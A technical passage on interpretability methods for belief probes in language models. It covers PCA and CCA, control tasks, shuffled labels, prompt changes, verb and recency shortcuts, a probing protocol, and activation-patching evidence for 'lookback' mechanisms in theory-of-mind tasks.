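Bortoletto and colleagues also describe PCA as minimising the risk that a probe relies on spurious patterns. PCA does limit how much noise the probe can memorise, because the probe has only ten weights, but it doesn't prevent the probe from relying on shortcuts. If the phrase "does not see" changes the activations a lot, PCA will rank that change highly and keep it.

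### A direction that PCA throws away

PCA can also discard the belief information a researcher is looking for. Suppose there are two topics, each with one statement that is true for the character and one that is false, and each activation has only two numbers. One number encodes the topic and the other encodes the belief label.

| Story and statement | Topic axis | Belief axis |
|---|---|---|
| Barista, true for her | 10 | 1 |
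| Barista, false for her | 10 | −1 |
| Mango farmer, true for him | −10 | 1 |
| Mango farmer, false for him | −10 | −1 |

Both columns average zero. The variance is 100 along the topic axis and 1 along the belief axis, and the covariance between them is 0. The first principal component is therefore the topic axis, with 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. A probe trained on only that component would do no better than guessing, because a true and a false statement about the barista both have the value 10 on it. A probe trained on the belief axis, which has the remaining 1% of the variance, would classify every statement correctly.

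A probe on both numbers can use the belief axis, although an ordinary probe is slightly biased towards high-variance axes. Bortoletto and colleagues' probes, like most, are trained with a penalty on large weights. An axis that runs from −1 to 1 needs ten times the weight of one that runs from −10 to 10 to produce the same change in the total.

Matched stories offer a way around the problem. For each topic, the researcher averages the activations for the true and false cases and subtracts that average from both. The barista's average is (10, 0), so her two activations become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the farmer's become the same pair. The topic axis now has no variance, so the first component is the belief axis, which accounts for all the remaining variance.

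PCA can miss the belief direction if the researcher takes only one difference per topic, true minus false. In the example, this difference is (0, 2) for both the barista and the farmer. PCA centres the differences by subtracting their average, also (0, 2), which leaves nothing. In this case, it is better to skip PCA and use the average difference as the direction.

In BigToM the researcher must also decide which stories to match. Let S and F be the earlier cues s and f, recoded from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1, so that the product S × F is +1 exactly when the statement is true for Noor. The average activation for each of the four versions of her story can then be written as

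a = t + S·p + F·q + S·F·r

where t is what the four versions share, p is the effect of her seeing the swap, q is the effect of the statement, and r is the part that tracks whether the statement is true for her. Four points can always be written this way, so the averages for one story never differ along more than three directions.

Subtracting the version where she did not see the swap from the one where she did, with the statement about almond milk in both, removes the topic. The result is 2p + 2r, which mixes her belief with the effect of the words "sees" and "does not see". The same subtraction with the oat milk statement gives 2p − 2r. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves 4r, which is the belief signal alone. A direction made from only one of these differences might therefore mostly reflect the wording.

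PCA could mislead even after the topic is removed. If p and q in the formula are large and r is small, the first two components will hold the two raw cues, which are not enough for a linear probe. In Mistral-7B, r may well be small, since Zhu and colleagues' best protagonist probe scored only 78%.

The subtraction removes only what is constant within a story. If the model represents a mistaken belief about milk along one direction and a mistaken belief about flowers along another, r differs from story to story, and averaging will mix the two directions.

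PCA sometimes finds a labelled contrast without using the labels. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) compares recall questions with reasoning questions in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The first principal component captures most of the average difference between the two sets. This is probably because recall and reasoning questions differ in nearly everything, from vocabulary to length, whereas the two versions of the Noor story differ only in a few words near the end.

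### Choosing directions with the labels

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Zhu and colleagues used to draw their plots, avoids the variance problem by using labels. It looks for a direction u in the activations and a weighting c of the labels whose values correlate as strongly as possible:

correlation = uᵀ C_ay c / √(uᵀ C_aa u × cᵀ C_yy c)

C_aa is the covariance matrix of the activations, C_yy is that of the labels, and C_ay is the covariance between the two. The formula divides by the variance along u, so a direction doesn't score higher just because the activations vary more along it. In the barista and farmer example, the topic axis has a correlation of 0 with the belief label and the belief axis has a correlation of 1, so CCA would pick the belief axis even though it holds only 1% of the variance.

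CCA then finds a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first. It can produce at most as many pairs as there are labels. Zhu and colleagues do not say which labels they used, but using both the oracle and protagonist labels would give two pairs, one for each axis of a two-dimensional plot.

Both methods describe the activations without testing whether the model makes any use of them. A researcher can instead train a subspace for its causal effect. This involves running the model on two stories, for example one in which Noor saw the swap (the base) and one in which she did not (the source), and replacing part of the base activation with the same part of the source:

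new activation = a_base + RRᵀ(a_source − a_base)

The columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. Training adjusts them until the replacement changes the model's answer from almond milk to oat milk, which should happen if R has captured what Noor believes. The number of dimensions then has a clearer meaning, because the researcher can lower k until the replacement stops working. Searches like this have found a shared core of three dimensions.

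With enough freedom, training could find a subspace that pushes the model towards "oat milk" through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, so the result has to hold for new stories and different kinds of object.

### What a clean plot can prove

Zhu and colleagues' plots show two typical kinds of attention head. In one, a straight line separates the statements that are true in the story from those that are false, but no straight line separates them by the protagonist label. In the other, each label has a line that separates true from false. They offer the plots as basic intuition and caution that the geometry in the full space can be much more complicated.

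Caution is warranted because a method that uses labels can separate points even when there is no real difference between them. Suppose a researcher labeled 400 story-statement pairs by tossing a coin, then fitted the labels to the 128 numbers of one attention head. The fit would explain, on average, 128/399 of the variance in the labels, or 32%. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.57, enough to put roughly three quarters of the points on the correct side of a line. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the separation would normally be perfect. A plot made with CCA is therefore evidence only if it shows stories that were not used to choose the axes, and Zhu and colleagues do not say whether theirs does. Their probes' accuracy on held-out stories is better evidence.

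PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't produce a separation by fitting them. If the true and false statements form distinct groups in a PCA plot, the difference between them is real and large, though it might be a difference in something other than belief. Overlap in the plot is only weak evidence that the groups don't separate, because they may separate perfectly along a later component that the plot doesn't show.

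The arrangement of the clusters also matters, because four clusters, one for each row of the label table, can appear even if the model has not combined the two cues. In that case, the two clusters labelled true for Noor sit at opposite corners, whereas an axis that tracked her belief would put them side by side. A plot that colours the points only by cluster, without marking which are true for her, does not show this difference.

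In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about a person's goals, beliefs and next actions in first-person video. For one of them, LLaVA-Next-Video, they plotted attention-head activations on the first two principal components. One plot compares original videos with copies they had altered to make the model answer wrongly. The two groups partly overlap but have distinct shapes, and Liu and colleagues infer that "true" and "false" occupy a subspace rather than a single axis. The plot does not establish this, because two groups can spread differently along a second component even if one direction is enough to tell them apart.

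Their other plot compares correct and incorrect answers to questions about goals, and again some of the points overlap. Neither plot compares a character's false belief with reality, so they provide little evidence about false-belief representations in particular. They do show a limit of matched pairs. Each question has several wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues found that these lie in different directions from the correct one, so no single average difference could describe them all. They grouped the wrong answers into clusters and trained an encoder to find a separate direction for each cluster.

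## Checking what a belief probe has picked up

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise the labels of a few hundred story-statement pairs, even when the labels are random. Researchers therefore test it on pairs held out of training, where memorised labels should not help.

This works only if the held-out pairs have nothing specific in common with the training pairs. Suppose the training set contains the story in which Noor sees the swap, and the test set contains the version in which she misses it. The statement "The pitcher contains almond milk" has the oracle label "true" in both. A probe could memorise that label in training and classify the test pair correctly without any information about what happened in the story.

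### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

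selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

The next table gives some of their results in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real tags, but it learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped a lot, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help. Hewitt and Liang consider probes with hundreds of hidden units too large, which is one more reason to prefer Zhu and colleagues' linear belief probes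 to their networks with 256 units.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite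 way. Measuring selectivity this way means assuming that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, but activations that clearly identify each word make random tags easy for almost any probe to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that memorises produces a longer message.

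### Shuffled belief labels

Bortoletto and colleagues ran a control of this kind for belief. They randomly permuted the protagonist labels among the story-statement pairs, and probes trained and tested on the permuted labels stayed at chance in all their models. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and permuted labels, is about 30 points for Llama-2-13B but only about 10 for Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues judge Pythia's accuracy too low to show selectivity.

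This control is much easier to pass than the one with random tags. A word's random tag is the same in training and testing, so memorising it improves the test score. A permuted label has no connection to any other pair, so a probe that had memorised every training label would still score 50% on the test pairs. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that their probes cannot learn random labels, but only accuracy on the training pairs could show that. The control does rule out memorisation of isolated pairs, one label being more common than the other, and a scoring mistake as explanations for the real scores. A closer counterpart to the random tags would be to give each statement one random label and keep it the same in every version of the story. If a probe scored well on those labels, it would indicate leakage between the training and test sets.

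A leak of this kind might explain why probes on the real protagonist labels scored below 50% in the early layers. Bortoletto and colleagues blame overfitting, which often began within the first ten of up to 1,000 training iterations. When they stopped training the probes on Llama-2-7B-chat earlier, the probes scored at chance. They had the same problem when they reproduced the work of Zhu and colleagues, whose code raises every accuracy below 50% to 50%.

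Overfitting alone should lower a probe's accuracy to 50% at worst, as it did with the shuffled labels. The exclusive-or pattern in the protagonist label could explain accuracy below that. If an early layer carries the two cues without combining them, a linear probe that fits three of Noor's rows in training must get the fourth wrong. Splitting each template's rows between the training and test sets would then push protagonist probes below chance. It would also help oracle probes, because a statement memorised in training keeps its label in the test set. A careless split could therefore exaggerate the gap between protagonist and oracle accuracy. This is a conjecture, since Bortoletto and colleagues do not say how they split the pairs for probing.

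A larger limitation of shuffling is that it can't distinguish a probe that detects belief from one that relies on a shortcut. Shuffling breaks every connection between text and label, including any shortcut, so a probe that relies on one will do well on real labels and badly on shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property in question. This is too generous for belief, because high selectivity is equally compatible with a cue that happens to correlate with the label.

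A finer control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Activations from early steps work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the step. Shuffling labels within each step preserves the link between step and label but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by averages of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

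For the oracle label in BigToM, a researcher could split the statements into those that describe a mishap, such as wilted flowers, and those that do not, then shuffle the labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only that statements describing mishaps tend to be true. The difference in accuracy between this probe and one trained on the real labels would measure what else the real probe had learned.

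### Four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy holds up under changes to the text by altering the original prompt in four ways. They plot accuracy by layer and mainly describe the direction of each change in accuracy.

| Change | Noor example | Protagonist probes | Oracle probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Ten meaningless tokens come before the statement | Generally lower | Still high |
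| Misleading statement | "The water valve is closed", from another story, follows the statement about Noor | Lower in every model | Slightly lower, about 95% |
| Time specification | The statement begins "In the end" | Generally lower | Still high |
| Initial belief | Before the swap, the story states that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher | Still high |

They conclude that the models' representations of the all-knowing view are robust, but those of other people's beliefs are brittle. *Agentic Large Language Models* agrees, and says the brittleness of the models' answers extends to their representations. That is possible, but a probe can also lose accuracy while the representation stays intact.

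The reason for the lower accuracy depends on whether they trained new probes for each prompt, which they do not say. If they reused the original probes, ten random tokens might lower every weighted total by 1. A true statement that used to score 0.5 would then score −0.5, and the probe would get it wrong. True and false statements would still be as far apart as before, so moving the threshold would restore the accuracy. If they did train new probes, such a shift cannot explain the lower accuracy, which means that the last token carries less linearly readable information about the label.

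The misleading prompt has a problem either way, because the probe reads the last token, which now belongs to the sentence about the water valve. Whether an earlier statement was true for Noor has little relevance at that token, so the model may not represent it there, though it might still do so at the end of her own statement. Oracle accuracy holds up at the same token, so the model does carry some information about the earlier statement forward, but predicting the oracle label may require only the statement's wording.

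Some of the contrast between the two labels also comes from their different starting accuracies. If a probe's scores follow a bell curve, 98% accuracy means that the average true statement lies 2.05 standard deviations above the threshold, and 80% accuracy means 0.84. If the extra text widens both curves by a quarter, these distances shrink to 1.64 and 0.67, and the accuracies fall to 95% and 75%. The weaker probe loses five points and the stronger one three, even though neither representation is more fragile than the other.

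Specifying the time with "in the end" was supposed to help, because a statement can be true at the start of a story and false at the end. But the protagonist label is ambiguous in this way only when Noor sees the swap. If she misses it, she believes throughout that the milk is oat milk. (Bortoletto and colleagues get this wrong in their example, where Noor misses the swap but ends up believing that the milk is almond milk.) The phrase could therefore clarify at most half the pairs, which may explain why it did not help, but not why accuracy fell.

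Stating the initial belief gives the model a sentence to match against the statement, which could make the task easier without improving how the model works out beliefs. But matching alone reveals only which milk the statement names, so the higher protagonist accuracy still requires information about what Noor saw.

A probe trained on one prompt may do badly on a changed prompt either because the representation is fragile or because the probe doesn't transfer. An experimenter could tell which by training a second probe on the changed prompt and testing both probes on both prompts. If the second probe did as well on the changed prompt as the first did on the original, the information would still be there and only its direction or threshold would have moved. If the second probe also did badly on the changed prompt, the representation at that token would be weaker.

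### "Thinks" and "goes"

In the prompts that Bortoletto and colleagues print, the statement begins "Noor believes", but their illustration of the dataset shows only "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". This difference could also matter, because Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that verbs for mental states can change a model's answers a great deal.

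The study tested 17 open-weight models on 192 variants of a false-belief story, 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. The versions differ in whether the main character sees somebody move an object, in the order in which the text mentions the two locations, and in the last sentence, which either names a mental state ("John thinks the wine is in the...") or describes only an action ("John goes to get the wine from the..."). The model's answer is the location to which it assigns the higher probability as the next words.

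With "thinks", the models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. The next table shows this for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, at the end of pre-training. It gives the percentage of stories for which each model named the original location, calculated from Kouwenhoven and colleagues' accuracies. The original location is the right answer only if the character missed the move.

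| Model size | "Goes", missed the move | "Goes", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7B | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13B | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32B | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

The 13B model scores 94% on false-belief stories with "thinks", but it also names the original location in 81% of the stories where the character watched the move. Changing the verb shifts its answers by 55 points and changing what the character saw shifts them by 28, each averaged over the other factor. The model does respond to what the character saw, but a test that used only "thinks" and only false beliefs would badly overstate how much.

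Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from how people use "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" may doubt that Bo went, because a speaker who was sure would probably say "knows". As a result, "thinks" often appears in text with a mistaken belief, and human readers show a similar bias. The models could have learned this without memorising the test, and a search of OLMo 2's training data did not find these scenarios.

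Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found the same verb effect with the same stories. They also changed the last sentence to name the character who had moved the object. This character always knows where the object is, so the right answer is always the new location. But OLMo 2 13B put more probability on the original location when the *other* character had missed the move, and also when the verb was "thinks". Part of what looks like tracking one person's belief may therefore be a less specific signal that someone in the story is mistaken, and a belief probe could pick up that signal too.

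Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the verb's effect has an identifiable direction inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They subtracted the model's last-token activations for each "goes" story from those for the matching "thinks" story, then averaged the differences to get a "think vector". They added this vector to the activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model answered. For each scenario, they built the vector from the other eleven, so it could not contain the answer to the story they tested. The vector worked best in layers 10 to 12.

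Adding the vector to stories with "goes" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as if the sentence had said "thinks". Subtracting the vector had the opposite effects, and also raised accuracy on true-belief stories that said "thinks". Adding it to false-belief stories that already said "thinks" lowered accuracy, which fits this pattern less well. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute that drop to redundancy.

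Kouwenhoven and colleagues call the vector the causal driver of the behaviour. The experiment supports a causal role for the contrast between the two sentences, but the sentences differ in more than the verb. One describes a state and the other an action, and their endings also differ ("in the" versus "from the"). They propose repeating the test with verbs such as "believe" and "assume", and checking whether the vector also disturbs answers to factual questions. The main lesson for belief probes is that a direction can improve false-belief scores without improving how well the model tracks who knows what.

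### Recency and copying

A model can also answer correctly by choosing whichever location the text mentions last. This recency shortcut works on every ordinary true-belief story and fails on every false-belief one, while choosing the first location does the reverse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues balanced the order of the locations, so neither shortcut can explain the effect of "thinks".

BigToM offers less protection against this kind of shortcut. In the Noor story, almond milk is both the final contents of the pitcher and the milk mentioned last, so a probe could predict the oracle label from whether the statement names the most recently mentioned milk. This may be one reason oracle probes do so well even on the smallest Pythia model, which has only six layers. Writing half the stories so that the coworker "pours in almond milk to replace the oat milk" would remove this correlation, because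 those stories would mention the old contents last.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) built this protection into its stimuli. In one task, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The researchers randomised who paints last independently of whom Carol sees, then compared accuracy for the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the orders. If both orders were equally common, it scored nearly 100% in one and a little over 70% in the other.

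Copying is an even simpler shortcut. After "Anna believes the cup is blue", a model can complete "Anna thinks the cup is" by repeating the only colour in the text. If the text contains two colours, copying either one indiscriminately gets half the items right. Steele and colleagues tested a 3B model that could not track what one person thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. The second score fell below 50% because the model tended to give the cup's real colour.

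Randomising the order and using two values removes these shortcuts. A model could still follow a rule such as "if the text says somebody did not see, choose the earlier item", so the stories also have to vary how they convey that a character missed something.

### A protocol for belief probes

The following checks rule out simpler explanations for a probe's success. A probe that passes all of them may still have found information that does not determine the model's answer, or that would be the same for an outdated photograph as for a person with a false belief.

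1. Split the data by story template, so that every version of the Noor story and every statement about her pitcher is either in the training set or in the test set. Choose the layer and the probe's settings on a third set of templates.
2. Use equal numbers of all four rows of the label table. Vary which item the text mentions last, whether the statement contains "believes", and how the reader learns what the character saw. "Noor was in the storeroom" can replace "Noor does not see".
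3. Train control probes on shuffled labels, on one random label per statement, and on real labels shuffled among examples that share a suspected cue. Report accuracy on the training pairs as well as the test pairs.
4. Report accuracy for each row and each order of mention separately, because an average can hide a row that the probe always gets wrong.
5. Pair the same stories with statements about what the coworker believes. The coworker made the swap, so a probe that tracks the named character's belief should follow what is in the pitcher here, whatever Noor saw.
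6. Apply the finished probe, without retraining, to stories from another dataset and to prompts in a different format. Then train a new probe on the new material and compare the two, to find out whether a drop comes from the activations or from the old probe.

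## How a model looks up what a character believes

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers can copy part of the activations from one story into the model's run on another, then check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses it to work out step by step how three models answer questions about a character's belief.

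In this account, the models label each person, object and drink in a story by its order of appearance. When a question follows, attention heads use these labels to find the right drink, so the models do part of the computation only after the story has ended.

### Two stories and one swap

In the first story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the second, Carla goes first and fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. Both prompts include a question about what Carla believes is in the cup and end with "Answer:". The right answers are coffee and tea.

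A researcher runs the model on both stories and stores the activations. The model then reads the first story again, but at one layer the researcher replaces the residual stream at the last token, the colon, with the vector from the same place in the second story. The later layers continue from there. The answer shows what the vector was carrying:

- "Coffee" means that the vector did not yet carry anything that determines the answer.
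- "Tea" means that it already carried the answer itself.
- "Beer" means that it carried a reference, such as "the drink that came first". In the second story that drink is tea, but in the first it is beer.

"Beer" is the most informative result because it is not the right answer to either story, and the second story doesn't mention it. Prakash and colleagues found this result in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. Swaps at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". This means the last token holds something that points to the answer for almost twenty layers before it holds the answer itself.

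The general method behind such tests is causal abstraction. Researchers first write down an algorithm that might describe the model, with named variables such as "which drink is the answer, the first or the second". They then match each variable to a part of the activations and make the same change in both places. In the algorithm, they set the variable to its value from the second story. In the model, they copy over the matching activations. The score is

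interchange intervention accuracy = pairs where the altered model and the altered algorithm give the same answer / all pairs tested

A high score means that the model gives the answers the algorithm predicts, even when they are wrong. In the example, "coffee" is correct, but "beer" counts as a success because the algorithm predicts that mistake. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, drawn from those the model normally answers correctly.

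### Choosing which part to swap

The residual stream of Llama-3-70B is a vector of 8,192 numbers per token. Swapping all of them transfers everything the vector contains, so Prakash and colleagues also searched for a small subspace that has the same effect when swapped.

Prakash and colleagues describe the search in the first preprint, posted in 2025. They stored activations from 500 samples at the tokens where the full swap had worked. They then applied singular value decomposition, which, like the closely related PCA, produces perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they feature in the data. Next, they trained a mask to select some of these directions, so that the swap replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them. The training loss has one term that raises the score of the answer the algorithm predicts and another that controls how many directions the mask keeps.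 They used 80 pairs for training and another 80 for validation.

Unlike PCA, the mask can keep a direction with little variance if swapping it changes the answer. But the mask can only keep or drop existing directions, not rotate them. If a variable lies along a single line that combines ten of those directions, the mask may have to keep all ten. The rank of the subspace, which is the number of directions kept, may therefore overstate how many dimensions the model uses.

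### The CausalToM stories

Swaps like these require pairs of stories that differ in controlled ways, which existing datasets lacked. Prakash and colleagues therefore built CausalToM, whose stories all follow the same pattern as the one about Bob and Carla. Two characters each fill one opaque container, and the question is what one of them believes about one of the containers. The stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 possible contents.

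The prompt also specifies that a character has a belief about a container only if they filled it or could watch someone else fill it, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown". By default, Carla has no belief about Bob's bottle. Three of the four templates add sentences about visibility, and if these state that Carla can observe Bob's actions, she does have a belief about his bottle.

Of the fifteen models tested, only three scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences. Prakash and colleagues examined those three: Llama-3-70B-Instruct (95% without the sentences and 92% with them), Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (88% and 97%) and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (96% and 91%). The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct unless stated otherwise.

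The researchers first mapped roughly where information travels. In one test, the first story mentions David instead of Bob, so the model answers "unknown" when asked about Bob. Copying in the activations for "Bob" from a story that does mention him should change the answer to "beer". This test and similar swaps for containers and drinks showed that information about the character and object in question reaches the last token first, and that information from the drink's own token replaces it in later layers. The map does not show what form the information takes, which the algorithm is meant to explain.

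### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues call the operation that recurs throughout their algorithm a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, the copy at the later token is the pointer, and the information beside the address is the payload. The model uses the pointer to find the address and retrieve the payload, roughly as a cloakroom attendant uses the number on a stub to find the matching tag and the coat it is pinned to.

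Attention heads can do the matching. Each head multiplies the residual stream r at the later token t by one matrix to get a query, and the residual stream at each earlier token s by another matrix to get a key:

q = W_Q r_t, k = W_K r_s

attention from t to s ∝ exp(q·k / √d), where d is the length of the query

If the pointer and address match, q·k is large and the head attends to that token. Suppose the exponent is 4 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer". If we ignore all other tokens, "coffee" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or 98%, of the attention. The head then copies information from each token in proportion to the attention it gets, so nearly all of the information comes from "coffee". The pointer and address only need to match after the two multiplications, so they can be different vectors.

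Prakash and colleagues suggest why training would produce this arrangement. The model reads the story before the question, and working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful. Labelling the important tokens makes any of them easy to find later.

### From "Carla" to "coffee"

Applied to the first story, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. At "Carla" and "cup", the model forms ordering IDs, which are labels for whether something is the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object. "Coffee" gets a label too, as the second state, the study's general term for what an object contains.
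2. At "coffee", attention heads bring in the labels of Carla and the cup. The token now holds "second character, second object" as an address, with "second state" beside it as the payload. This binds the three together.
3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up the same two labels, which attention heads then copy to the colon at the end. There they serve as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and a head brings the label "second state" to the colon. This is the binding lookback.
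5. "Second state" now serves as a pointer in its own right. It matches the state label at "coffee", and this time a head fetches the word itself. This is the answer lookback, which takes place between layers 52 and 56.

The next table shows the swaps used to test these steps. The ranks come from the figures in the first preprint, where 9 is presumably the pointer's rank and 30 the payload's.

| What the swap should change | Tokens swapped | Predicted answer | Layers where it worked | Rank of subspace |
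|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs | Characters and objects, with the drinks frozen | beer | 20–34 | 167 |
| Binding | The two drinks | beer | 33–38 (strongest) | 14 |
| Pointer for the answer lookback | Final colon | beer | 34–52 | 9 |
| Payload of the answer lookback | Final colon | tea | after 56 | 30 |

The prediction in the last row held for all 80 pairs, both with the full vector and with the subspace, though the true rate on new pairs from the same templates could plausibly be as low as 96%. Prakash and colleagues plot the accuracy of the other swaps as curves and describe only the layers where those swaps worked.

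The binding test used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the activations at "coffee" and "beer" with those at the same words in the second story. Since the words are identical, only their addresses should change. "Beer" now has the address "second character, second object", which the question's pointer will match, so the model should answer "beer". Replacing the activations produced this answer most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

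That range does not quite fit the algorithm. The swap also gives "beer" the label "second state", which the answer lookback does not use until layer 52. If the algorithm is right, a swap at layer 45 should still produce "beer". The weaker effect after layer 38 may mean that the state label takes a different route from the one in the algorithm.

Testing the ordering IDs took an extra step. Changing Carla's label from second to first should change both the address at "coffee" and the pointer at the colon, since the label becomes part of each. The two would still match, and the answer would stay the same. To break the match, the researchers changed the labels of the characters and objects but froze the activations at the drinks. The pointer then becomes "first character, first object", which matches the old address at "beer". As predicted, the model answered "beer" at layers 20 to 34, but only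 with the drinks frozen. This result would be hard to explain if the label were copied to only one place.

The swaps at the colon are less specific than the table suggests, because at layer 34 the colon could hold either the pointer for the binding lookback ("first character, first object") or its result ("first state"). Copying either one into the first story leads to "beer". Prakash and colleagues ran separate tests for the question's labels and found them at the colon by layer 34. They also compared the subspaces with the weights of individual attention heads and found that heads in later layers read most strongly from the pointer's subspace when forming their queries, as the answer lookback requires.

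### When Carla can see Bob

If the text adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, she knows what is in his bottle. The model cannot record this at the tokens that describe the bottle, because they come before the sentences about who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model forms a label for this relationship, called a visibility ID, at those later sentences. A visibility lookback from the question then uses the ID to retrieve information about the observed character.

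The tests use two stories. In the first, Carla fills a cup with beer, Bob fills a bottle with coffee, and neither can see the other. Asked what Carla believes is in the bottle, the model answers "unknown". In the second, the drinks are tea and water, and Carla can see Bob. The tests swap activations from the second story into the first. If a swap transfers only the fact that Carla can see Bob, the answer to the first story should change from "unknown" to "coffee". The swaps replace full activation vectors, so these tests have no subspace ranks.

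Swapping the visibility sentences worked at layers 10 to 23, and swapping the question and everything after it worked after layer 31. Neither swap was enough on its own in the layers between. According to Prakash and colleagues, swapping only one set of tokens leaves the pointer at the question mismatched with the address at the visibility sentences. Swapping both sets together worked from layer 10, including in the layers where neither swap worked alone.

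The combined swap is weaker evidence than it seems. It replaces every token from the visibility sentences onwards, and no earlier token can contain information about who sees whom. Whatever the mechanism, the altered run therefore represents Carla as able to see Bob, and it will produce "coffee" if the swap happens before the model retrieves the drink. The gap is more informative, but it also fits a simple transfer of information over several layers, where each single swap captures only part of the information. It is unclear why the effect starts at layer 10, since swapping all the tokens of a sentence in the first layers should have the same effect as rewriting the sentence.

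Prakash and colleagues are more tentative about what this lookback retrieves. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the first one and to the story sentence about the observed character, separately and together. Each block reduced accuracy, so the model does retrieve something from these earlier sentences. They suspect it is the observed character's ordering ID but acknowledge that stories with two characters cannot settle the question.

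### The same swaps on BigToM

Nobody in the CausalToM stories so far is actually wrong about anything, so the tests on BigToM matter a good deal. Prakash and colleagues could not repeat all their experiments there, because the stories lack the necessary structure, and they call the results preliminary. Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed similar layer ranges on both datasets:

| Swap | CausalToM layers | BigToM layers |
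|---|---|---|
| Final token, pointer to the answer | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token, the answer itself | after 56 | after 59 |
| Sentence about what the character saw | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question only | after 31 | after 26 |

In one pair of stories, the first is about the barista, and its correct answer is "almond milk", the second of two possible contents. The other story is unrelated, and its answer is "thrilling plot", the first of two. Copying the final token's activations from the unrelated story into the barista story made the model answer "oat milk", the first of the two milks. The copied reference cannot have been a word, and it is unlikely to have been a fixed position in the text, because the two stories are worded differently.

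The copied signal might have marked each milk as out of date or current, rather than being an ordering ID. The barista story mentions the old milk first, so copying either kind of signal would change "almond milk" to "oat milk". Stories that mention the current milk first would distinguish the two explanations.

The final token seems to hold a pointer in both CausalToM and BigToM, but Prakash and colleagues report that the directions encoding it differ significantly between the two datasets. A probe trained on CausalToM could therefore fail on BigToM even if the model solves both in the same way, so a failure to transfer is not good evidence of a different mechanism.

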